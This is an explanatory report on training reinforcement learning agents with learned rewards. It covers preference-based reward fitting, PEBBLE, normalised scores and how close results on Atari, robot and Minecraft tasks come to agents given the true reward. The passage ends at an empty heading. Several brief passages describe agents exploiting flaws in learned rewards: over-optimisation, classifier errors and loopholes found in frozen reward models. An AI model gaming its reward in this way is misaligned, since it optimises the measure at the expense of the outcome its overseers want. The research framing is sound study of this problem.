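# Sample efficiency and final performance of reinforcement learning agents trained on learned rewards

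## What is a learned reward, and what does a performance claim about it say?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a physics simulator or the bench in front of a robot arm. In one environment step it takes an action and receives an observation. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. A further number, the reward, rates each step, and the total over time is the return. Training changes the policy so as to make the return as large as possible. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, write the objective for a policy π as

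$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here R(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the expectation averages over randomness in the policy and the environment.

For some tasks, a programmer can write the reward function R by hand. For a simulated walking robot, a few lines can reward staying up and moving forward and subtract something for motor effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two harder examples, a robot that cleans a table and one that scrambles an egg. It is unclear what to write for these tasks. The function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

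A learned reward is a reward function that is fitted to data and then used to train an agent. The true reward is the reward or outcome measure that defines success on the task, and the agent does not see it during training. Learned rewards are motivated by tasks where no code for the true reward exists, but in most benchmark experiments it does exist, and researchers withhold it to test how well the learned reward replaces it.

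### Where learned rewards come from

The data can be comparisons, in which a person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. Each judgment is called a label. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores, and because a person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to perform it.

When people can perform the task, a reward can be learned from their demonstrations instead. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which the expert's recorded behaviour would be optimal. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal), so methods add an assumption. The maximum-entropy version, which Yu and colleagues describe, assumes that the expert produces each course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of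 its return.

Robotics laboratories often use a success classifier, a network that looks at camera images and estimates whether the task is complete. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, sets the reward to r(s) = log p(e|s), where p(e|s) is the classifier's probability that state s shows the completed task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced its successor, HIL-SERL, which uses one classifier per task and a simpler reward that is positive on completion and zero otherwise. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) needs only examples of success. It takes its negative examples from the agent's current behavior, so it keeps updating the classifier as the agent improves.

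Pretrained vision-language models remove the need to collect data for each task. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a model called MineCLIP on narrated YouTube videos of Minecraft. The reward is MineCLIP's score for how well a 16-frame snippet of play matches a written goal. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a general vision-language model to rate any episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), using about 45,000 scored robot episodes.

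For language models, the counterpart is a learned grader. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to list the flaws in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, using human experts' scores as the target. They then trained a second model to write proofs, with the grader's score as its reward. A verifiable reward instead comes from a fixed check with no learned part, such as a comparison with the known answer. Shao and colleagues wanted a learned grader because a final-answer check accepts right answers with wrong reasoning, and because many theorems have no final answer to check.

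Reward code written by a language model is a borderline case of a learned reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lists it as one way to get a reward from a pretrained system, alongside preference labels from AI models, similarity scores and direct questioning of a model. But nobody fits the code to labels, and once written it works like a reward written by a programmer. If the developers also choose among drafts by looking at the true scores of trained agents, the chosen code depends on the true reward. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), is another borderline case. Its reward is learned, because it trains on a network's predictions, but that network was trained on rewards recorded in the game. Its success is therefore weak evidence about tasks that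 have no reward to record.

### From comparisons to a reward

Turning comparisons into numbers takes a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and σ¹ and σ² for two clips, each a sequence of observations o and actions a. The model sets the probability that a person prefers the first clip to

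$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

If the learned rewards add up to 3 over the first clip and 1 over the second, the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred is about 0.88. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving each player's predicted chance of winning.

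Fitting means adjusting $\hat r$ until these predictions agree with the labels as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{i}\big[y_i\log q_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\big]$$

where q_i is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip of pair i, and y_i is 1 if they chose that clip, 0 if they chose the other and one half for a tie. In the example, a person who picks the first clip adds 0.13 to the loss and one who picks the second adds 2.13. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make slips even when one clip is far better.

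The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If the clips are of equal length, adding 5 to the reward of every step doesn't change any prediction. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the learned reward, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled its output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before using it to train the agent.

Agent and reward then train together, in three processes that run side by side:

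1. The agent acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward to all the comparisons collected so far.

Labels are collected throughout training because an improving agent keeps reaching situations that no earlier label covers. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. But collecting labels during training means the reward changes while the agent is learning. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, describes how the PEBBLE algorithm addresses this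 by recomputing the rewards of all the agent's stored experience each time the reward model changes. To make experiments fast and repeatable, the benchmark replaces the person with a simulated teacher, a program that answers the comparison queries from the true reward, with or without deliberate mistakes.

Not every learned reward needs the loop. The RoboReward model and the HIL-SERL classifiers are complete before the robot starts to practise on them.

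### Sample efficiency and final performance

Sample efficiency is how few environment steps, or how few labels, an agent needs to reach a stated score. One count can fall while the other rises, so researchers have to specify which one they mean. Final performance is the agent's score on the true reward, or on an independent judgement, at the end of a training budget fixed in advance.

The agent that learns fastest need not perform best at the end of training. *Res-HIL* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, ran HIL-SERL on five tasks. Its success rates were 90, 30, 10, 0 and 0% after ten minutes of training, and 100, 94, 84, 0 and 0% at the end. A reader who saw only the ten-minute figures would expect HIL-SERL to fail at the second and third tasks. The final figures alone would also leave out how quickly the study's own method learned a cable task that HIL-SERL never solved, reaching 92%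 within ten minutes. The 84% depends on how success is defined, since an insertion counts as a failure unless the prescribed edge goes in first.

Sample efficiency and final performance both refer to the true reward. The return under the learned reward is always available, but it is evidence of neither. Training usually raises it whatever the reward computes, so a rising curve shows only that the optimiser works. The return's units are also arbitrary, as the Bradley-Terry formula shows. In joint training the reward itself changes, so the early and late parts of the curve measure different things. Worse, an agent may learn to exploit the reward's errors. *SERL* warns of states in which the classifier wrongly reports a high probability of success, and with over-optimisation the learned reward keeps rising while the true score falls.

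*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives an example of agents performing well when trained on a faulty learned reward. An agent in an 11-by-11 grid earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The researchers fitted a reward model to the true rewards for an expert's moves, and the fit was close. When they removed the goal block from the image, the learned reward was still near 1. The model had learned to give reward when no goal was visible, which is how the grid looks when the agent is standing on the goal. Agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a second grid with two goals. But the researchers point out that if the grid contained an object that deletes the goals, an agent following the learned reward would go straight to it and earn a true return of zero.

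Some published success rates have the same weakness in a milder form. Fan and colleagues used the game state to determine success on Minecraft tasks with an exact success condition. They report success above 90% on open-ended tasks such as digging a hole or laying a carpet, but they judged those with MineCLIP, the model that had supplied the reward. They found good agreement between MineCLIP and human judges on a subset of tasks, and the reliability of the figures depends on that check. Shao and colleagues likewise used their own grader to score 91 in-house problems, but they had mathematicians mark the competition proofs, so the competition results deserve more weight.

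### A common scale

Raw scores mean little across tasks. A return of 820 may be superb in one game and hopeless in another. The usual yardstick is the true-reward agent, an agent trained by the same algorithm with access to the true reward. With a random policy as the zero point, the normalised score is

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{learned-reward agent}-\text{random policy}}{\text{true-reward agent}-\text{random policy}}$$

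where all three terms are scores on the true reward. Suppose that a random policy scores 100, the true-reward agent 900 and the learned-reward agent 820. The result is 720/800, or 0.90: the learned reward recovered nine tenths of the improvement that the true reward made possible.

B-Pref, by Lee and colleagues, uses a plain ratio without subtracting the random policy's score. That would give the agent 820/900, or 0.91, but it would also give the random policy 0.11. Adding 1,000 points to every score would raise the agent's ratio from 0.91 to 0.96 with no change in behaviour. "Normalised" returns from two papers may therefore not be comparable.

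The first formula fits the RoboReward experiments on a real robot arm well if the zero point is changed to a pretrained policy before any reinforcement learning. The reference agent learned from success labels given by a person. The normalised values below are calculated from the success rates Lee and colleagues report.

| Reward in training | Move toy monkey | Normalised | Open drawer | Normalised |
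|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Person's success labels | 75% | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 0.64 | 80% | 0.88 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 0.07 | 45% | 0.44 |

Each rate comes from 20 trials, so one additional success by chance would raise the RoboReward-trained arm's score on the monkey task by 0.07.

A score measured against a reference agent depends on which agent is chosen and how precisely its performance is known. In the MineDojo task of hunting a cow, the agent trained on the learned reward MineCLIP succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with 48.3% for an agent trained on a hand-written, step-by-step reward and 0.3% for one rewarded only on success. The MineCLIP agent's success rate is therefore 1.7 times or nearly 300 times that of the reference, depending on which of the other two agents is used. The 48.3% is an average over three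 runs (a run is one complete training with one random seed) with a standard deviation of 36 points.

### "State of the art" on a "complex" task

"State of the art" can mean three things in this literature. The weakest is that a method beats others that receive the same feedback. In B-Pref, PEBBLE beat an updated version of the 2017 method in most environments when both learned from the same simulated teachers. Such a result ranks the methods but doesn't show that either performs well, and both often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers.

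A stronger claim is parity with the true-reward agent, meaning a normalised score near 1. Christiano and colleagues stated in 2017 that they aimed to do nearly as well as an agent with access to the true reward. The RoboReward results show that the weaker claim can hold without parity. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error of 22 reward models on RoboReward's own benchmark, but a robot trained with it still performed worse than one trained with human labels. Even parity does not imply strong performance, because a weak algorithm may leave the true-reward agent itself far below the best known result.

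The strongest performance claim is that no other agent does better on the task, whatever its training signal. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. The learned reward contributed to this score, but so did a large pretrained model and a heavy search at test time, which started from 64 candidate proofs per problem and refined them for up to 16 rounds.

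The meaning of "complex" has also changed. Before 2017, researchers who learned rewards from preferences worked on control problems with about four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues included a pole-balancing task called "pendulum" in their experiments as an example of that earlier work, but their own tasks were Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. By 2024, Luo and colleagues had trained real robot arms to whip a block out of a Jenga tower and fit a timing belt after one to two and a half hours of practice, using human demonstrations and corrections to supplement the classifier.

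The most famous Minecraft results do not come from rewards fitted to human judgement. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game from scratch, but *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) points out that DreamerV3 needed a hand-designed reward and a simplified set of actions. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, from recorded play with recorded rewards. The agents trained on MineCLIP worked on milking cows and fighting spiders instead.

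The true score in a game or simulator is available at any moment, but there is no such score for proofs in ordinary language, the task of DeepSeekMath-V2. The closest thing to a true reward for these proofs is the judgment of a mathematician who reads them line by line.

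## How close do these agents come to agents given the true reward?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games to compare agents trained on learned rewards with agents trained on the true reward. The agents trained on learned rewards performed almost as well on all the robot tasks, but on only some of the games.

### The first results, on robots and Atari games

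The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and ranged from keeping a pendulum upright to making a four-legged robot walk. On each task, a simulated teacher compared 1.5-second clips and gave 350, 700 or 1,400 labels. Scores are averages over five runs. With 700 labels, the learned-reward agents nearly matched the true-reward agents on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable and their runs differed more from one another. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better than the true-reward agents.

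In the standard versions of these tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so an agent can work out that falling matters without seeing any reward. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues removed the early endings and instead added a penalty to the true reward, which the agent had to learn from the labels. But these rewards were easy to learn. Each was at most a quadratic function of the reward model's inputs, such as positions and speeds, and changed from step to step. The researchers also dropped the usual penalty for large motor forces, because a person can't see those forces in a clip. The near match is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the reward is rare or hard to compute.

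The Atari games were harder because the reward model had to work from screen images, with the score blacked out so the model couldn't use it. Agents trained for 50 million steps, with three runs per setting and clips of 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, agents trained on learned rewards matched or came close to the true-reward agents with 3,300 simulated labels. In Seaquest and Q\*bert they came close but took longer. In Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up but still improved a lot, often clearing the first level of Space Invaders and scoring 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

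In Enduro, a racing game, both kinds of agent struggled. Agents score points by overtaking, and an agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone. The true-reward agent therefore had little to learn from, and simulated labels based on the same points didn't help. A normalised score would mean little here because its denominator, the true-reward agent's improvement over random play, would be close to zero.

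Even 5,500 labeled comparisons, each of two 25-step clips, cover at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps the agents took. Christiano and colleagues also ran each task once with human labels, using 700 comparisons for the robot tasks and 5,500 for the games. People took three to five seconds per comparison, or 30 minutes to 5 hours per experiment. The results were usually similar to or slightly worse than those with simulated labels.

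### What demonstrations add

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, gave the agent some expert play to start from. They tested nine games. Six came from the 2017 set, without Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because random exploration gets almost nowhere in them. Training went as follows:

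1. An expert game tester plays three to nine episodes of the game, and the agent learns to copy the tester's moves.
2. The agent plays, and a teacher compares pairs of clips from its play. In one version, a program adds automatic labels that prefer the expert's clips to the agent's.
3. The reward model fits these labels, and the agent trains on the learned reward for 50 million steps. The expert's moves stay in its memory throughout, and new labels arrive at a falling rate.

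Ibarz and colleagues used 6,800 labels in their full schedule and about 1,100 in their smallest. Most of their experiments used a simulated teacher, with three runs each. Combining demonstrations with preference labels beat pure imitation in most games. Ibarz and colleagues report seven of nine games in their abstract, but every game except Private Eye in their results section.

Demonstrations mattered most in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents without them made no progress. Points are so rare in these games that clips from an agent early in training almost never contain one. If neither clip contains a point, the simulated teacher labels the pair a tie. The Bradley-Terry loss on a tie is smallest when the predicted preference is one half, which happens when the reward model gives both clips the same total reward. A reward model trained only on ties, however many, can therefore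 fit its data perfectly by giving every state the same reward, which leaves the agent with nothing to optimize.

An agent that starts by copying an expert reaches places where it can score points. Its clips then differ from one another, so the labels become informative. This took little expert play. The five demonstration episodes for Montezuma's Revenge total about 20 minutes. Across the games that depended on demonstrations, a fifth of the data, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly.

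In Private Eye, only part of the final score can be credited to the learned reward, because much of it comes from the expert. Imitation alone did well, and adding preference labels seriously hurt performance unless the automatic labels were included.

### The gap in nine games

Ibarz and colleagues also list scores for the same algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, trained on the true reward. The table compares these with the learned-reward scores (full label schedule, with automatic labels) and the game tester's average score. The last column, calculated for this report, divides the learned-reward agent's score by the true-reward agent's, without subtracting a random policy's score from either. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so 21 is added to both before dividing.

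| Game | Expert player | True-reward agent | Learned-reward agent | Ratio of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 11 | 19 | 1.25 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 | 1.22 |
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 5,170 | 4,100 | 0.79 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 | 0.65 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 21,800 | 14,000 | 0.64 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,930 | 1,200 | 0.62 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 | 0.33 |
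| Breakout | 38 | 310 | 85 | 0.27 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 12,400 | 500 | 0.04 |

Across games, agents trained on a learned reward scored a median of 64% as much as agents trained on the true reward. The figure ranged from almost 0% to more than 100%.

Ibarz and colleagues warn that comparing these agents with one given the true reward is unfair, because the true-reward agent gets a reward at every step, whereas the labels cover less than 1% of the other agent's experience. They argue that a fair comparison would show the true-reward agent its reward on only 1% of steps, and that it would then do very badly. This is a good argument about efficiency, but measuring how much performance is lost when the true reward is unavailable requires the fully informed agent as the reference.

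The gap also depends on the learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues compared their agents trained without demonstrations with the 2017 agents, which used a different algorithm. In BeamRider, the 2017 agents scored about 10,000 on a learned reward, nearly twice what deep Q-learning from demonstrations achieved on the true reward. In Enduro, the newer agent scored 1,600 and the 2017 agent scored zero. Doubling the labels from 3,400 to 6,800 had a smaller effect than the change of algorithm in both games, and it lowered the score in BeamRider. The ratio of 0.79 in BeamRider therefore applies to only one algorithm.

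### "Superhuman" in two games

Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro, compared with the game tester who recorded the demonstrations. The tester lost at Pong by eight points on average and never did better than a draw. In Enduro, the tester averaged 641 points, with a best score of 803.

The agents in this study mostly reached superhuman scores in games that the tester played badly. The Enduro agent's 1,200 points are almost twice the tester's average but only 62% of the true-reward agent's score. Ibarz and colleagues call the expert's Enduro performance relatively poor and found that the demonstrations did harm, since agents trained without them reached 1,600 points. Breakout would also count as superhuman on the published averages, at 85 points to the tester's 38, though the researchers don't claim it. In Q\*bert, which the tester played well, the agent reached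 16% of the human score.

### Humanoids, kitchens and Minecraft in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments use harder simulated tasks, but they don't always include a matched true-reward agent. The most useful numbers come from Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FOUNDER*. Their method needs no labels. A pretrained video-language model reads a written task such as "run", and a second network translates its output into a goal state inside a world model, which is a network that has learned to simulate the environment. The reward at each moment is

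$$r(z_t,z_g)=-D(z_t,z_g)$$

where z_t is the current state, z_g is the goal state and D is the predicted number of steps between them, as a fraction of the sequence length. The agent trains entirely inside the world model, which learned from recordings that contain no rewards.

Wang and colleagues normalised each score so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 1. The average over 19 tasks, with six runs each, was 0.81. The table covers the movement tasks for four simulated bodies, including Stickman, a simplified humanoid.

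| Task | Cheetah | Walker | Stickman | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Walk | – | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Run | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Flip | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.41 | – |

The average falls from 0.98 for standing to 0.92 for walking, 0.75 for running and 0.62 for flipping. A likely reason is that a single goal state describes standing well, whereas running and flipping are continuous movements. When Wang and colleagues replaced the predicted number of steps with a plain similarity score between the current state and the goal, the average for running dropped from 0.75 to 0.28, while the average for standing dropped only from 0.98 to 0.86. With the similarity reward, an agent asked to run could earn reward by looking like a runner without moving forward.

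Results for a simulated robot arm in a kitchen were just as uneven. The agent scored 0.97 or more at switching on a light, sliding a cabinet door and opening a microwave, but 0.60 at turning on a burner and 0.33 at moving a kettle.

These scores are measured against an expert policy, so the 0.19 shortfall includes whatever the agent lost by learning only from recordings, as well as any fault in the reward. The recordings may also have helped, because some came from the training of agents built for particular tasks, and a world model trained on competent running is a better starting point than one trained only on random movement. The result is good evidence that a text-based reward can bring an agent most of the way to expert behaviour when suitable recordings exist, but weaker evidence about an agent that must find the behaviour for itself.

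Wang and colleagues also tested their agent on five Minecraft tasks, such as shearing sheep and chopping trees, with three runs each. It matched or beat what they call an oracle on three of the five tasks. But this oracle was trained on MineCLIP, the video-based reward from MineDojo, so the experiment compares two learned rewards and doesn't show how close the agent comes to one given the true reward. The earlier MineDojo figures don't give a useful estimate either, because the agent rewarded only for success almost never succeeded at hunting a cow.

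### A hard case for older methods

Learning from labels while exploring is harder. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) tested R4, a method that uses ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" instead of comparisons. R4 takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and adjusts the reward model until the ranks agree with the ratings. A simulated teacher gave the ratings. The table shows average final returns over five runs, next to the best of four earlier methods on each task.

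| Task | R4 | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 627 (QPA) |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 293 (SURF) |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 502 (QPA) |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 (RbRL) |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 (RbRL) |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 30 (PEBBLE) |

Kharyal and colleagues plot the learning curve of a true-reward agent but don't list its final returns, so exact ratios aren't available. However, returns on these tasks can't exceed 1,000, and assuming the true-reward agent reached that maximum gives a lower bound on each ratio. On the humanoid, the plain ratio is at least 0.54 for R4 and at least 0.03 for the best earlier method.

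On the humanoid, the other three earlier methods finished with returns of about 5, and R4's returns varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 157. The size of the gap on this task therefore depends heavily on the method, and in 2026 several well-known methods still learned almost nothing there under a limited label budget. R4 also reached only 594 on standing with the walker, although standing is one of the easiest tasks and FOUNDER matched its expert on it. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a small label budget can evidently leave a large shortfall on a task that agents learn easily from other learned rewards.

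*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on six robot-arm manipulation tasks, including opening a door, stacking cubes and inserting a peg, and on two movement tasks. A language model and a vision-language model supplied the comparisons. Over five runs per task, the agents were competitive with a reference the researchers describe as an upper-bound oracle, and beat it at inserting the peg and at sweeping an object into a hole.

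This oracle also learned its reward from comparisons, but its labels came from the benchmark's true reward. Unlike the oracle, PRIMT's agents had help from a language model, which wrote programs that produced example behaviour for the early comparisons. It also made slightly altered, worse copies of preferred clips to show the reward model which steps had earned the preference. When the researchers left out these copies, final performance dropped significantly on the two tasks tested. Matching the oracle therefore doesn't show that AI-made labels are as good as labels from the true reward, since the extra clips may have made up for worse labels. The comparison also doesn't measure how far either agent was from one trained directly on the true reward.

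### Which tasks leave a large gap?

Sparse rewards and hard exploration occur together in these experiments, and without help they prevent learning entirely. They often stop the true-reward agent from learning too, which makes the gap between it and the learned-reward agent look smaller than one might expect. In Montezuma's Revenge, the ratio of the learned-reward agent's score to the true-reward agent's is 0.65, slightly above the median for the nine games, but the learned-reward agent earned only 9% of the expert's score and the true-reward agent 14%. Hero fits the expected pattern better, since the true-reward agent beat the expert and the learned-reward agent earned a third of the true-reward agent's score.

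The largest gap was in Seaquest, where points come often. The player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, and collects divers, whom it must bring to the surface before the oxygen runs out. None of the agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues learned to surface. One cause is that comparisons convey the size of a reward poorly. If one clip earns 10 points and the other 11, the simulated teacher gives the same label as it would for 10 and 100. The model can learn the difference only from other pairs that happen to link the two amounts. A person who hesitates over close calls would reveal some information about size through inconsistent answers, but the simulated teacher always picks the clip with more points. The agents therefore didn't learn that bringing divers up was worth much more than shooting.

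The other cause was the experiment's design. To avoid leaking information, Ibarz and colleagues hid the end of each game from the agent and used a penalty instead. The penalty for running out of oxygen was smaller than the gain from staying underwater and shooting for longer. They don't report whether the true-reward agent played under the same conditions, so the ratio of 0.04 probably overstates how much the learned reward hurt performance.

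There is limited evidence that a badly fitted reward model explains the remaining gaps. With simulated labels, a low score means either that the model failed to fit the true reward or that the agent failed to maximise the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned against true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and found reasonable agreement in most games, especially over the longer stretches. They concluded that poor fit was not the main problem. However, the plots used play from their own trained agents, so a model could match the true reward there and still be wrong in situations that only a better player reaches. When agents trained from scratch on frozen copies of the models, they did find loopholes in those for Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

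The Breakout results suggest that luck in exploration also plays a part. The best strategy is to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so the ball bounces around behind it. The demonstrations don't show this trick, and an agent's score depends greatly on whether it discovers it. Results varied widely between runs, and with only three runs, a ratio of 0.27 could partly reflect how many of the agents happened to find the tunnel. Atari scores can also keep climbing once an agent has a good strategy, whereas returns in the movement tasks stop at 1,000, so the same difference in skill can produce a larger gap in a game than in a movement task.

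There is less evidence on long tasks. Planning beyond the length of a 1.7-second clip helps in Seaquest and Breakout, and both games have large gaps, but each gap also has another explanation. The recent experiments don't add much because Wang and colleagues tested FOUNDER mainly on short tasks and left longer ones, which an agent would have to break into steps, for future work.

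## How should sample efficiency be counted?

A method can need few labels because its agent takes more environment steps, or few environment steps because its designers already had data from similar tasks. To compare methods fairly, researchers have to count five things separately: environment steps, labels, hours of human work, computation, and data gathered beforehand, such as demonstrations or pretraining data from related tasks.

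### What labels and steps cost

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of training one Atari agent. About 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Training took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor and cost about $25. Because these costs were close, they argued that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion depends on prices, since labels from an expert paid ten times the minimum wage would have cost $360, while computing would still have cost $25.

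The agents trained for 50 million steps. By these figures, a label cost 0.72 cents and a million steps cost 50 cents, so one label cost as much as 14,400 steps.

With such an exchange rate, one can compare methods that use different mixes. Suppose method A reaches the target score with 1,400 labels and 0.5 million steps, and method B reaches it with 400 labels and 2 million steps. B saves 1,000 labels and spends 1.5 million extra steps, so it is cheaper only if a label costs more than 1,500 steps. At the 2017 prices it easily is:

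| Method | Labels | Steps | Cost of labels | Cost of steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 0.5 million | $10.08 | $0.25 | $10.33 |
| B | 400 | 2 million | $2.88 | $1.00 | $3.88 |

The answer can be reversed on a real robot. If the robot takes ten steps a second, method A needs about 14 hours of robot time and method B about 56. B saves roughly one hour of labelling but uses 42 more hours of robot time.

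The number of labels is also a poor measure of human time. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole episodes. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons but needed less than ten times as much human time, because their clips lasted only one or two seconds. They also found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per label but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. Using longer clips can therefore reduce the number of labels without reducing human time.

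Data gathered beforehand needs different treatment because several tasks can share it. If S is the number of steps, L the number of labels, and c_S and c_L their prices, then the cost per task is

$$\text{cost per task}=c_S S+c_L L+\frac{F}{T}$$

where F is the one-off cost of the earlier data and T is the number of tasks that benefit from it. Papers that report only L are assuming that F is zero or T is very large.

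### How PEBBLE works

PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), the algorithm most later work uses as its baseline, was designed to save both steps and labels. It addresses a weakness of the 2017 method, which used on-policy learning. An on-policy algorithm learns from the current policy's experience and then discards it. An off-policy algorithm stores its experience in a replay buffer and learns from it many times, so it needs fewer steps. But each stored experience includes a reward, and when the reward model changes, all the stored rewards are out of date.

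On the simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE trains an agent as follows:

1. **Explore without labels.** For the first 10,000 steps, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The aim is to raise the state entropy, which measures how widely the agent's experience is spread over the possible states. Entropy is hard to compute, so PEBBLE uses a distance instead:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert$$

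Here s_t^k is the k-th nearest neighbour of the current state s_t among the stored states. The reward is high when the current state is far from everything the agent has seen.

2. **Choose comparisons.** Every 20,000 steps, the program draws a large batch of clip pairs, each clip 50 steps long. It sends the teacher the pairs for which the reward model's predicted preference is closest to 50:50, because the model has the most to learn from those answers. With a budget of 1,400 labels, the teacher gets 70 or 140 pairs at a time, depending on the task.

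3. **Refit the reward.** Three reward networks train on all the labels collected so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

4. **Relabel the buffer.** The program recomputes the reward of every stored experience with the new reward model.

5. **Train the agent.** An off-policy algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) updates the policy from the relabelled buffer until the next round of comparisons.

Without the exploration phase, the first clips would come from a policy that moves at random. A teacher has little basis for choosing between two clips of a robot twitching on the floor, so the first few hundred labels would be largely wasted.

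### What PEBBLE achieved, and why

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three movement tasks: cheetah running, walker walking and quadruped walking. A simulated teacher that made no mistakes gave the labels. Over ten runs per task, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched the performance of SAC trained on the true reward. For comparison, they rebuilt the 2017 method around PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. Even with up to 2,100 labels, this version didn't match PPO trained on the true reward.

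On six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, PEBBLE again matched SAC, but it needed many more labels. The budget was between 2,500 and 10,000 labels for four of the tasks, including opening a door and pressing a button, 25,000 for opening a drawer, and 50,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. At the 2017 labelling speed, 50,000 comparisons would take a person about 50 hours.

The two methods differ in more than their use of labels. PEBBLE explores first, chooses its comparisons by a different rule and learns with SAC instead of PPO. Comparing each method with its own true-reward agent removes only some of the better algorithm's advantage. The learning algorithm can also affect how many labels the reward model needs, because it determines which behaviour the teacher sees.

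Ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a method, separate some of these effects. Lee and colleagues ran their main ones on the quadruped's walking task with ten runs each:

- Relabelling the buffer significantly improved the performance of the off-policy agent.
- Adding the exploration phase made learning faster and raised final performance further.
- Choosing uncertain pairs beat choosing pairs at random on the quadruped. It brought no extra gain on the walker or the cheetah.
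- Labels on longer clips taught the reward model more than labels on single steps.

The PEBBLE paper also added the exploration phase to the PPO version, which improved its results on the quadruped and the walker, so the benefit of exploring first is not specific to SAC. However, none of these experiments changes only PEBBLE's learning algorithm, so it remains unclear how much of its advantage over the 2017 method comes from SAC. Relabelling has been widely adopted, but the evidence for it comes from one task.

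### Getting more from each label

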